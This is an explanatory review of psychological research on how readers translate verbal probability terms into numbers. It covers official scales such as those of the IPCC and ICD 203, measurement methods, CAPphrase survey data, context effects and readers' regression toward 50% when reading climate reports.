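# How Readers Interpret Verbal Probability Terms: The Empirical Studies

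## How do researchers find out what a reader takes "likely" to mean?

A verbal probability term is a word or phrase for how probable something is, such as "likely", "very unlikely" or "a real possibility". Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and doctors often use such terms to state their judgements of risk without giving a number. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes a survey of 442 students in which 65% preferred to express uncertainty in words but 70% preferred to receive it in numbers. Psychologists have studied what numbers readers assign to these terms since the 1960s.

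US intelligence officers ran into the problem before most of the psychological research on it was done. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by US agencies for policymakers, concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the text, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent answered that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman had thought they were much lower. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

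Kent and a colleague tried to standardize probability phrases with a table. Their first version assigned odds to eleven phrases, which drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support. The second assigned phrases to five probabilities: 93% (give or take about 6) was "almost certain", 75% (give or take 12) "probable", 50% (give or take 10) "chances about even", 30% (give or take 10) "probably not" and 7% (give or take 5) "almost certainly not". Some colleagues liked it and others laughed. Kent gave up hope of printing it in the back of every estimate.

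### Two official scales

Other organisations have since adopted tables of this kind, called official scales, which assign a numerical range to each of a few verbal probability terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, sets out its scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The US intelligence agencies follow the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) maintains.

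| IPCC term | IPCC range | ICD 203 terms (either set) | ICD 203 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain(ly) / nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely / probable | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
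| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |

The IPCC also allows "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%) where appropriate. ICD 203 strongly encourages analysts not to mix its two sets of terms in one product.

The IPCC's ranges sit inside one another. An event with a probability of 95% is both "very likely" and "likely", because Mastrandrea and colleagues define "likely" as 66% to 100%, with "fuzzy" boundaries. The ranges in the intelligence directive ICD 203 meet only at their endpoints. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that the IPCC's meaning is not the intuitive one, because a reader who sees "very likely" start at 90% could reasonably suppose that "likely" stops there. Whether a reader has understood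 "likely" correctly therefore depends on the scale. A reader who takes it to mean 95% is right by the IPCC's table but wrong by ICD 203, while a reader who says 60% is right only by ICD 203.

Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, compares the IPCC table with those of NATO, where "likely" covers 60–90%, and the European Food Safety Authority, where it covers 66–90%. He adds that organisations rarely check whether readers understand the terms as defined. To check this, researchers need a way to measure what a reader takes a term to mean.

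### From one number to a curve

The simplest measure is a best estimate, the single number a reader gives for the probability a term conveys. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports an early survey of this type among 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The questionnaire listed 41 expressions and offered chances out of 100, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer. "Likely" met this standard, with 83% of analysts within 10 points of 70, but Kent's "serious possibility" did not, at 49%.

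One of Wark's recording rules shows the weakness of the method. If a respondent ticked several adjacent boxes, Wark recorded the average, so he entered 50 both for someone who thought "possible" covered everything from 10 to 90 and for someone who thought it meant only an even chance. The best estimate is the same for both readers, though only the second has a definite number in mind.

Asking readers for a lower and an upper bound recovers some of the lost information. Wallsten, Budescu and three co-workers asked their subjects for both bounds in 1986. Wallsten and Budescu report that the median width of one person's range for a term, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.1 for "almost certain" and "almost impossible" and more than 0.5 for "possible". So a good part of the vagueness is within individual readers, separate from any disagreement between them. They also review a study by Hamm in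 which 65 people gave bounds for 19 terms. The median range was zero only for "absolutely impossible", "tossup" and "absolutely certain".

Bounds treat every probability between them alike, but a reader may accept both 0.55 and 0.75 as "likely" and still find 0.75 a much better example. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) tried to capture this difference with a membership function, a curve showing how well a term describes each probability from 0 to 1 for one person. The curve is at 0 for probabilities the term does not describe at all and at 1 for those it describes perfectly. It is not a probability distribution, because the area under it need not equal 1. A reader may give full membership to every value from 0.6 to 0.8.

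One method shows each probability as a spinner, a wheel of chance with two coloured sectors, so nobody has to give a number. People judge the relative areas of such sectors very accurately. *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) describes the procedure for a follow-up study with 20 graduate students. A phrase such as "likely" appeared at the top of a screen with two spinners below it. Yellow might fill 59% of the left spinner and 77% of the right. The student decided which spinner's chance of landing on yellow the phrase described better, then used a joystick to move an arrow toward that spinner, moving it further when the difference in fit seemed bigger. Each phrase had six spinners, which make 15 pairs, and every student judged all 15.

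The researchers turned the arrows into a curve by scoring each one from +1 (fully toward the left spinner) through 0 (the midpoint) to −1 (fully toward the right spinner). Each spinner's average score across its pairings, with the sign reversed when it was on the right, shows how well the phrase fits that spinner's probability compared with the others. Rescaling the averages so that none is negative and the highest is 1 gives six points on the membership function.

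Wallsten and colleagues tested whether such curves describe more than people's responses to a single task. In a second task, which reversed the first, they showed people one spinner and two phrases and asked how much better one phrase described it than the other. The curves from the first task predicted these judgements satisfactorily. Wallsten and Budescu concede that this is a fairly weak test, since the two tasks are so alike, and they cite harder ones. In one, people had to pick the larger of two probabilities as fast as they could, with some probabilities given in words and some in figures. A model that included the curves predicted the reaction times 70% better than the same model without them. In another, people bid money on lotteries whose chances a separate forecaster had described in words, and their bids were broadly in line with their own curves for those words.

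The curves are also stable. Rapoport and colleagues ran their two main sessions a day or two apart and found an average correlation of 0.86 between the two sessions' values. They also compared the spinner pairs with a quicker method, in which students saw one spinner at a time and rated how well the phrase fitted it. Both methods gave curves of nearly the same shape, but the ratings tended to produce higher curves, which make a term look vaguer. The rating curves were higher in 52 of 100 comparisons and lower in only about a dozen. When the students ranked the six spinners, their rankings agreed slightly better with the pairs (a correlation of 0.88) than with the ratings (0.82). The exact degree of vagueness in a published curve therefore depends partly on the method, and the curve's shape is safer to rely on.

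People's curves for "likely" also differ in shape, which a single number can't show. Some rise to a peak and then fall, which means that those people consider near-certainty a poor example of the word. Others keep rising to the top of the scale. Among the 40 curves that Rapoport and colleagues drew for "probable" and "likely", 20 had a single peak and 17 only rose. Wallsten and Budescu report a similar split for "very good chance", with 44% of curves of each kind. They caution that some of the rising curves might turn down if researchers tested probabilities closer to 1; Rapoport's spinners stopped at 0.95. Still, the two shapes resemble the two official definitions of "likely". A rising curve fits the IPCC's range, which runs to 100%, while a peaked curve is closer to the directive's, which ends at 80%.

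To compare many curves, researchers need to summarise them. One option is to take the peak. Another is a weighted average, in which each probability counts in proportion to its membership. Writing $\mu(p)$ for the membership of probability $p$, the centre $W$ and the spread $V$ are

$$W = \frac{\sum p\,\mu(p)}{\sum \mu(p)}, \qquad V = \frac{\sum (p-W)^2\,\mu(p)}{\sum \mu(p)}.$$

$V$ works like a variance, and its square root like a standard deviation. For example, an invented reader's curve for "likely" has memberships of 0.2, 0.6, 1, 0.8 and 0.4 at probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The memberships add up to 3. Multiplying each probability by its membership gives 0.10, 0.36, 0.70, 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 2.16, so $W = 2.16/3 = 0.72$. This centre is a little above the peak at 0.7 because the memberships are higher above the peak than below it. The weighted squared distances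 from 0.72 add up to 0.0368. Dividing by 3 gives $V \approx 0.0123$, whose square root is about 0.11.

A full set of spinner pairs takes a lot of a subject's time, so large online studies use shorter methods. Wintle and colleagues asked several hundred people for a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum for each term, and drew a triangle through the three answers as a rough membership function. The triangle's straight sides are an assumption, since people reported only the three points.

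### Scoring a reader against an official scale

Researchers can compare readers' best estimates with the range that an organisation's official scale prescribes. The hit rate is the share of estimates that fall inside that range. If 40 of 100 readers give a best estimate for "likely" between 55% and 80%, the hit rate under ICD 203 is 40%. The measure is easy to understand, but it depends on the width of the official range, since a wider range is easier to hit. In ICD 203, the range for "likely" spans 25 percentage points, compared with only 10 for "roughly even chance".

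Percentage overlap uses the reader's bounds instead. It is the length two ranges share, divided by the full span from the lowest bound to the highest. Wintle and colleagues give the example of a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, where ICD 203 prescribes 5–20%. The ranges share the 10 points from 5 to 15 and span the 19 points from 1 to 20, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%. If the ranges do not meet, the score is negative. A reader who answers 25–40% leaves a gap of 5 points in a total span of 35, for a score of −14%.

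The same person can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a reader says "very unlikely" could mean anything from 0 to 100%, with 10% as the best estimate, the answer counts as a hit but has an overlap of only 15%. Overlap can also be low when a reader gives a narrow range. An answer of 10–13% lies wholly within the official range but covers only 3 of its 15 percentage points, so it scores 20%.

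It also matters whose meaning researchers ask about. In their main experiment, Wintle and colleagues showed people sentences from intelligence reports and asked what probability the authors had intended, which tests whether readers understood the message. In a second part, they showed the terms alone and asked what each one meant "to you", which is closer to asking for people's own definitions.

### What the number leaves out

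All these measures represent a term's meaning as a point or range between 0 and 1. But two phrases can have the same numerical meaning and still lead people to different decisions. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Teigen and Brun (1999) studied what they call directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to the chance that an outcome will happen or to the chance that it will not. One way to find a phrase's direction is to ask people to complete a sentence with a reason. People mention a tennis player's strengths when explaining why she has "a chance" of winning, and her opponent's strengths when explaining why her victory is "uncertain".

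In the experiment that Teigen recounts, a patient named Marianne was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. One group learned that there was "some possibility" it would help, and nearly all said they would advise her to try it. A second group learned that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help, and only a third recommended it. Yet people took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%. Of the participants who received only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

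A researcher who collected best estimates for the two phrases would have found no meaningful difference between them. The effect also occurs with official scales. As Teigen observes, most of them use negative terms only for low probabilities, so a doctor who follows ICD 203 and calls a side effect with a 30% probability "unlikely" also draws the patient's attention to the chance of avoiding it.

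## How much do readers disagree, and what changes their interpretation?

Kent's colleagues took "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%, and a much larger group later gave the same range for "real possibility". *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (Mauboussin and Mauboussin, 2018), a *Harvard Business Review* article, reports a survey of 1,700 people outside the intelligence and scientific communities. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked them how often an event happens if someone calls it "likely", a "real possibility" and so on. In the results, which Collins (2018) summarises in *How likely is "likely"?*, the middle 90% of answers ran from 55% to 90% for "likely", from 20% to 80% for "real possibility", and from 90% to 100% even for "always". Women tended to give higher numbers than men. The Mauboussins advise people to use numbers, to base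 their subjective probabilities on objective benchmarks, and to practise.

The respondents judged each phrase without an event attached. One person may have had rain in mind and another a war, so the spread in their answers may reflect the events they imagined as well as how they interpreted the phrase. Because anyone could take the survey online, the respondents may not be typical of the public.

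### Which phrases divide readers most?

Adam Kucharski has since run a larger online quiz and released the answers as an open dataset called CAPphrase. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than 5,000 people made over 150,000 judgements. They gave each of 19 phrases a number from 0 to 100% and also compared phrases in pairs. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the spread of the numbers for all 5,174 respondents. The table lists eight of the phrases, from least to most disagreement.

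| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | 3.7 |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 5.8 |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 10.3 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 11.3 |
| Improbable | 10% | 1–30% | 11.6 |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% | 12.0 |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% | 17.7 |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 20.5 |

Answers varied most for "realistic possibility", with a standard deviation twice that for "likely". The phrase is an official term in the UK, where, Kucharski notes, it means a 40–50% chance. The median answer was higher, at 60%. By contrast, at least four in five people gave exactly 50% for "about even".

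"Likely" and "probable" had the same median and the same middle range. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, had already found the two words numerically synonymous, using three methods on 18 expressions. They also found that positive terms mostly lie closer to 50% than their negatives. CAPphrase has the same asymmetry: the median is 25 points above 50% for "probable" and 40 points below it for "improbable". ICD 203, by contrast, gives "unlikely" and "improbable" a range that mirrors the one for "likely" and "probable". The median CAPphrase answer for "unlikely" is barely within the directive's 20–45% range, and the one for "improbable" is well below it.

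Some of the spread comes from people giving inconsistent answers. Each person compared ten pairs of phrases, and some chose differently when the last pair repeated the first in reverse order. Others judged one phrase more probable than another but later gave it the lower number. The group split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable. People also favored round numbers. More than half of all estimates were multiples of 10, and one person in five rounded every answer. A 10-point gap between two medians may therefore reflect a single step of rounding.

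A few people probably misread the question. In *CAPphrase*, the page that documents the dataset, Kucharski gives the example of someone who misreads "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". For this reason, he drops answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean. Thimons kept every answer, which may be why "highly unlikely" has a larger standard deviation (12.4) than "unlikely" in his figures, even though the middle 80% of its answers cover a narrower range.

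Nationality and age explain very little of the disagreement. Kucharski estimates that Americans give numbers 1.03 times as high as British people do for the same phrase, or about 77% where a British person would say 75%. People aged 55 to 64 give numbers 0.97 times as high as people aged 35 to 44 do. But about two thirds of the respondents lived in the UK or the US, and most were native English speakers. Thimons adds that they were highly educated and may often come across such phrases at work. The general public could disagree more.

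People also disagreed less about 19 phrases when they saw them in an ordered list than when the order was random, according to a 1991 study by Hamm that Wallsten and Budescu review. Kucharski randomised the order for each CAPphrase respondent. An official scale is an ordered list, so its readers may agree somewhat better than those respondents did, even before they look at the numbers.

### Stable averages, scattered individuals

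Andreadis, Chan and colleagues reviewed 24 studies in which laypeople gave numbers for verbal probability terms used in health (*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, 2021). "Rare" averaged 10% and "very likely" 84%, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common". One patient may therefore think a "rare" side effect is more likely than another patient thinks a "common" one is.

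Laypeople's average estimates are far from what drug regulators intend. European Commission guidelines for medicine labels define "rare" as 0.01–0.1% and "common" as 1–10%, but laypeople's averages were 10% and 59%. Across two large studies with 1,053 participants, an average of 70% gave a number outside the Commission's range for the term. Anyone who answers in whole percentages will miss the range for "rare", but can still give an answer within the range for "common".

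Average interpretations differ much less between groups than individual answers differ between people. "Likely" averaged 72% in the health studies and 73% in CAPphrase, and "unlikely" averaged 18% and 19%. Mosteller and Youtz found the same stability in 1990, when they combined 20 studies of 52 expressions. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe the result as broad agreement between populations on most expressions. "Possible" was the exception. Some people put it near zero and others near 50%, so its average of about 37% represents neither group well. Even for other terms, a writer who knows the average can predict how a large audience will interpret a word, but not how a particular minister or patient will.

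Petridis and colleagues gave 19 language models 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with the human averages of Mosteller and Youtz. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave mostly higher numbers. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models' answers were also more symmetrical. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people. Petridis and colleagues concede that human usage may have shifted since the older studies, and in CAPphrase the same sum is about 92. Petridis and colleagues tested each expression without an event attached. In earlier work they summarise, Belem and colleagues attached expressions to statements and found that a model gives the same expression a higher number if it rates the statement as true. People show this effect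 too, but much more weakly.

### How common the event is

A base rate is how common people think an event is before they hear about a particular case. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, tested whether the base rate changes how people interpret a phrase. Their first subjects were professional weather forecasters, who might seem hard to sway because the US National Weather Service regulates their vocabulary. According to Wallsten and Budescu, in forecasts of rain or snow "slight chance" means 10% or 20%, "chance" means 30% to 50%, and "likely" means 60% or 70%.

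The weather forecasters judged medical statements. On average, they took "chance" to mean 39% when it referred to a twisted ankle from a soccer game being sprained rather than broken, which is very common, and 18% when it referred to severe, life-threatening effects of a flu shot, which are rare.

The experiment shows that forecasters do not carry an official definition over to subjects their rule doesn't cover. It does not show whether the definition works in weather forecasts, where they use it every day, so it does not fully support Wallsten and Budescu's conclusion that "meanings cannot be legislated". A life-threatening reaction is also more serious than a sprain as well as rarer, and seriousness may have affected the forecasters' interpretations separately from rarity.

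The second experiment avoided this weakness. Students read pairs of forecasts with similar content but different base rates. A separate group had judged the base rates beforehand. In Wallsten and Budescu's example, readers took "probable" to mean a higher probability when the forecast was for snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than when it was for snow there in October.

Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found that the students' answers looked like some kind of average of the phrase's own meaning and the base rate. If $m$ is the number a reader would give the phrase alone, $b$ the base rate and $w$ the weight of the phrase, a simple version is

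$$r = w\,m + (1-w)\,b,$$

where $r$ is the number the reader ends up with. Take an invented reader who puts "probable" at 70% and gives it three quarters of the weight. If the reader thinks it snows 60% of the time in December, "probable" comes out at 67.5%. If the October figure is 10%, it comes out at 55%.

In the experiments, the base rate strongly affected neutral terms such as "possible" and high terms such as "usually", but had much less effect on low terms such as "rarely". A single fixed weight would shift every phrase by the same amount, so the weight has to depend on the phrase. However, Tsao and Wallsten found that people's membership functions for low as well as medium phrases changed with the number of possible outcomes (two or four). This may be another form of base-rate effect, since one outcome out of four starts with a lower chance than one out of two.

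Base rates can also affect how readers interpret a probability even when it is given as a number. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes an experiment by Windschitl and Weber, who told all participants that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Some participants believed the traveller was going to Calcutta, and others believed it was Honolulu. The Calcutta group described the 30% chance in stronger words, such as "somewhat unlikely" where the Honolulu group tended to choose "quite unlikely", and later remembered a higher number.

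### How serious the event is

Serious illnesses are generally rarer than mild ones, so comparing serious and mild outcomes often means comparing rare and common ones too. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, tried to separate the two influences. People estimated the probability a doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. According to Patt and Schrag, people at first gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions, as rarity alone would predict. After they learned that the conditions were equally common, their numbers rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening conditions. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor base rate explained.

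People may interpret a probability term as a higher probability when the event is severe because severity draws their attention to higher probabilities, a proposed "worry effect". Bonnefon and Villejoubert propose a different explanation, politeness, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006). Someone who hears "you will possibly go deaf" may suspect that the doctor is nearly sure and is softening the news. They asked 810 people in France to imagine their doctor saying they would "possibly" suffer from deafness, and from insomnia, which is about as common there. The participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. On average, their ratings peaked at 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia.

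The participants then said whether they thought the doctor was unsure or being tactful. For deafness, 60% chose tact, compared with 17% for insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the peaks were almost identical, at 56% and 57%. This fits the politeness account well, but participants answered the question about tact after rating the probabilities, so some may have chosen "tactful" to make sense of a high number they had already given.

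Other studies did not find that readers assign higher probabilities to a term when the event is more severe. Patt and Schrag asked science students at Boston University to imagine a television forecast that called an event "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". The most common answer was 1–10% for a devastating hurricane near Boston and 10–33% for early snow flurries. Patt and Schrag think people expect forecasters to exaggerate dangers and so discount their words. But the two events did not have equal base rates, so the students may have given the hurricane a lower probability because they thought it was rarer.

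Wallsten and Budescu also report a 1991 study by Sutherland and colleagues, in which cancer patients responded similarly to verbal descriptions of two side effects of a blood transfusion, illness and death. Death is worse than illness, but patients may also think it rarer, so the two effects may have cancelled out. In the health studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, people gave slightly lower probabilities for severe events. "Rare" averaged 10% for severe events and 14% for mild ones, while "common" averaged 43% for severe events and about 50% for mild ones. Each figure comes from only three studies, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

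The best evidence for a severity effect comes from studies that made the outcomes equally common. Even in those studies the effect was modest, and in Weber and Hilton's experiment it reversed for threats to life. Reports about grave dangers seldom deal with equally common outcomes. A reader who thinks a catastrophe is very rare may well take "likely" to mean a lower probability than usual, however worried they are about it.

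Whether an outcome is good or bad also makes a difference. Mullet and Rivet used 24 French expressions in predictions about schoolchildren. On average, people assigned higher probabilities to the expressions in predictions that a child would pass a test than in predictions that the child would fail. People may expect most children to pass, which would make this another base-rate effect. Cohen and Wallsten found a similar pattern with lotteries, where that explanation is less plausible.

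### Why a sentence can increase disagreement

Putting a phrase in a specific context can increase disagreement, even though readers are then all considering the same event. Beyth-Marom found this with political forecasters in 1982, and Brun and Teigen found it with students in 1988. For most expressions, people's numbers varied more in a specific context than without one. Wallsten and Budescu think this is probably because people interpret the context itself differently.

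The averaging formula shows how this could happen. Suppose two readers both interpret "probable" as 70% when they see it alone, and both give that number three quarters of the weight and the base rate one quarter. They then read that snow is "probable" in October. One reader thinks the base rate for October snow there is 60%, and the other thinks it is 10%. Their answers are 67.5% and 55%, although they agree about the word itself. If readers share a base rate, averaging brings their answers closer together. Two readers who interpret a phrase alone as 60% and 80%, but agree on a base rate of 50%, end up at 57.5% and 72.5%.

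So surveys that present phrases without context, such as CAPphrase, may understate how much readers disagree when interpreting forecasts of wars or new technologies, where they start with very different ideas of how common the event is. Stating the base rate along with the judgement might help in such cases.

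## Do readers take official terms as closer to 50% than intended, and why?

In studies of climate reports, readers mostly interpret official probability terms as closer to 50% than intended, so their errors don't cancel out on average. This pattern is called regression toward 50%. For example, a reader might take "very likely" to mean 80%, when the IPCC intends at least 90%, or "very unlikely" to mean 30%, when it intends at most 10%.

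Psychologists had found a similar pattern before anyone tested the IPCC's scale. Wallsten and Budescu review two experiments with very different methods, one of their own from 1990 and one by Fillenbaum and co-workers from 1991. In both, people who received a forecast in words generally gave it a value closer to 50% than the sender had intended. Fillenbaum's group also found that membership functions were wider for phrases someone else had chosen than for those people had chosen themselves. These experiments compared recipients with speakers, so part of the gap may come from receiving a phrase rather than choosing it. The speaker knows which probability prompted the phrase, but the listener has to allow for several, and when the phrase lies near the end of the scale, most of the alternatives are closer to the middle.

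### Thirteen sentences about the climate

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's terms as its authors intend. They recruited 223 volunteers aged 18 to 71, 60% of them students, through a University of Illinois newsletter and paid them $10 each. After filling in questionnaires about the environment and climate change, the volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" appeared in three sentences each, and "more likely than not" appeared in one. For each sentence, participants moved a slider to show their best estimate of the probability the authors had intended, and then the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

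The study had four groups. The control group saw only the sentences. The translation group also saw the IPCC's table and could click to reopen it at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each term. The results below are for the 132 people in the control and translation groups, who saw no numerical ranges in the text.

| Term | IPCC range in 2007 | Median best estimate | Hit rate |
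|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 33% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 54% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 51% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 27% |

The median for "very likely" was only 4 points short of the official range, although a quarter of participants put the term below 70%. The medians for "likely" and "unlikely" fell almost exactly on the official limits. The largest gap was for "very unlikely", whose median was 23 points above the official range and no different from the median for "unlikely".

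Having the table on request helped little. People's lower and upper bounds both fell within the official range 13% of the time in the control group and 19% of the time in the translation group. For "very likely", the figures were 3% and 6%. Best estimates for that term improved more. They missed the official range for 75% of the control group and 58% of the translation group. But people with the table put terms in the wrong order about as often as people without it, for example by giving "likely" a higher number than "very likely".

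### A national sample, then 24 countries

Volunteers from one university community may not resemble the public, so Budescu, Por and Broomell repeated the experiment in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans. The regression toward 50% was much stronger. According to Wintle and colleagues, the mean best estimates were 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely", even though two thirds of the participants had access to the IPCC's table of numbers. The average hit rate was 21% without the table and 19% with it.

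Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that readers in Budescu's research took "very likely" to mean 62% on average and "very unlikely" to mean 41%. The article does not name the study, but the figures would fit the 2012 survey. The gap matters, according to the article, because the press quotes each IPCC report most often on whether humans are causing global warming. The IPCC called this "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. A reader who took the 2007 wording to mean 62% would have thought that scientists saw more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

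In the largest study, Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson (2014) surveyed 25 samples in 24 countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Each participant read eight IPCC sentences, two for each of the four main terms. One group could consult the IPCC's table, and the other saw the ranges in the text. In every sample, people interpreted the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC's authors intended. Wintle and colleagues report a hit rate of 27% for the group with the table. Participants clicked on the link to the table only one time in eight, so most of that group's answers came from people who had not just looked at the official definition.

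### Are the official ranges too extreme?

The IPCC's cut-offs may be more extreme than ordinary usage. In the 2014 survey, participants also said what the four terms meant to them in daily life, without seeing them in a sentence. Budescu used the American answers to calculate which cut-offs would best match people's own meanings. By that standard, the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much too narrow and too close to the ends of the scale.

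This explains the 2009 result for "very likely" well. Laypeople in the pooled health studies put the term at 84% on average, close to the median of 86% for the climate sentences. Readers seem to have given the term its everyday meaning, which lies just below the IPCC's range. The result for "very unlikely" is harder to explain this way. Its median in the climate sentences was 33%, but the median answer in the CAPphrase quiz was 20% for plain "unlikely", and "very unlikely" should be lower still. Something other than ordinary usage must have raised the 2009 median.

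The way the IPCC wrote its ranges may also confuse readers. The 2007 table gave only one bound for most terms, such as "> 66%" for "likely", so the only number readers saw was the end of the range nearest 50%. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris, Por and Broomell (2017) in which people's answers shifted less toward 50% when the range gave both bounds ("66–100%").

Open-ended ranges can't have caused the regression toward 50% in the 2009 control group, though, because that group never saw the table, and its estimates were further from the official ranges than those of the group that did. Open-ended ranges may partly explain why the table helped so little.

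### "Unlikely", and "unlikely that it will not"

In *Never Say "Not"*, Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the 2009 answers for "very likely" and "very unlikely". The IPCC's ranges for the two terms are mirror images, so the researchers subtracted each answer for "very unlikely" from 100% to compare them. In the control group, the mean best estimate was 81% for "very likely" but only 65% for "very unlikely" after the subtraction (35% before it). Participants also disagreed more about "very unlikely". In three of the four groups, about a quarter of participants gave it an upper bound above 80%, seemingly because they misread the sentence or the task.

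Some of the sentences were easy to misread. Three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative. One, for instance, called it "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent. The double negatives came from Budescu and colleagues, not the IPCC. To get three sentences for each term, they had replaced "likely" or "very likely" with its negative in four sentences, including these three.

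The heat-wave claim also appeared in its original form, with "very likely" and no "not". The two sentences make the same claim, so one person's best estimates for them should add up to 100%. The average sum was 112%, but the median was close to 100%.

Smithson and colleagues suspect that some respondents found the double negatives especially confusing, but they note that the data cannot separate the effect of the negative term from that of the double negative. There is also evidence that the double negatives did not cause most of the regression toward 50%. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, and only one of the three "very unlikely" sentences had a double negative.

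Negative terms were also much rarer in the real report than in the experiment. In *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* (Shaping Tomorrow's World), Smithson counts 63 official terms in the 2007 report, only six of them negative: five uses of "very unlikely" and one of "extremely unlikely". In the experiment, six of the 13 sentences used negative terms. Readers of the 2007 report therefore rarely met the kind of wording that produced the worst result of 2009.

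Negative terms may have another drawback that a reader's best estimate would not show. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that these terms lead readers to doubt the evidence and the scientific consensus behind a statement. Readers who suspect that scientists disagree might then choose a number closer to 50%, but they could also doubt the consensus without doing so.

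### Do people read what they want to believe?

Someone who doubts that humans are changing the climate has a motive to take "very likely" as less than 90%. The 2009 study found only weak evidence that such motives affect interpretation. On most of the questionnaires, people who were more concerned about the environment gave higher numbers for "very likely", but not for the other terms, and Budescu and colleagues concluded that there was no consistent pattern. The 2012 and 2014 surveys did find that interpretations were correlated with ideology and with beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues did not detect a similar correlation between political orientation and best estimates for sentences from intelligence reports.

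Motivated reading could therefore explain why some readers of climate reports give more regressive answers than others, but it poorly explains the general tendency. Recipients also gave regressive answers in the 1990 experiment, where the forecasts were about lotteries. Americans' everyday meanings for the IPCC's terms were also less extreme than the official ones when the terms appeared without a climate sentence.

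For at least one sentence in the 2009 experiment, doubt about climate change should even have pushed answers away from 50%. The sentence called a large, abrupt change in an ocean circulation "very unlikely" during this century, and a sceptic would have no reason to raise that probability.

### How averaging exaggerates the effect

A probability scale ends at 0 and 100%, so a person who misreads an extreme term can miss by much more in one direction than in the other. Suppose that 80% of readers take "very likely" to mean 95%, while the other 20% misread it as "very unlikely" and answer 5%. The mean is

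$$0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 5 = 77.$$

The median is still 95%. A researcher who reported only the mean, 77%, would find that readers fell 18 points short, although four out of five answered 95% and nobody answered close to 77%.

More generally, let $m$ be the number that careful readers give, in per cent, and $e$ the share of readers who reverse the term and answer $100 - m$. Then

$$\text{mean} - 50 = (1 - 2e)(m - 50).$$

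Reversals shrink the mean's distance from 50%. In the example, $1 - 2e$ is 0.6, so a distance of 45 points becomes 27.

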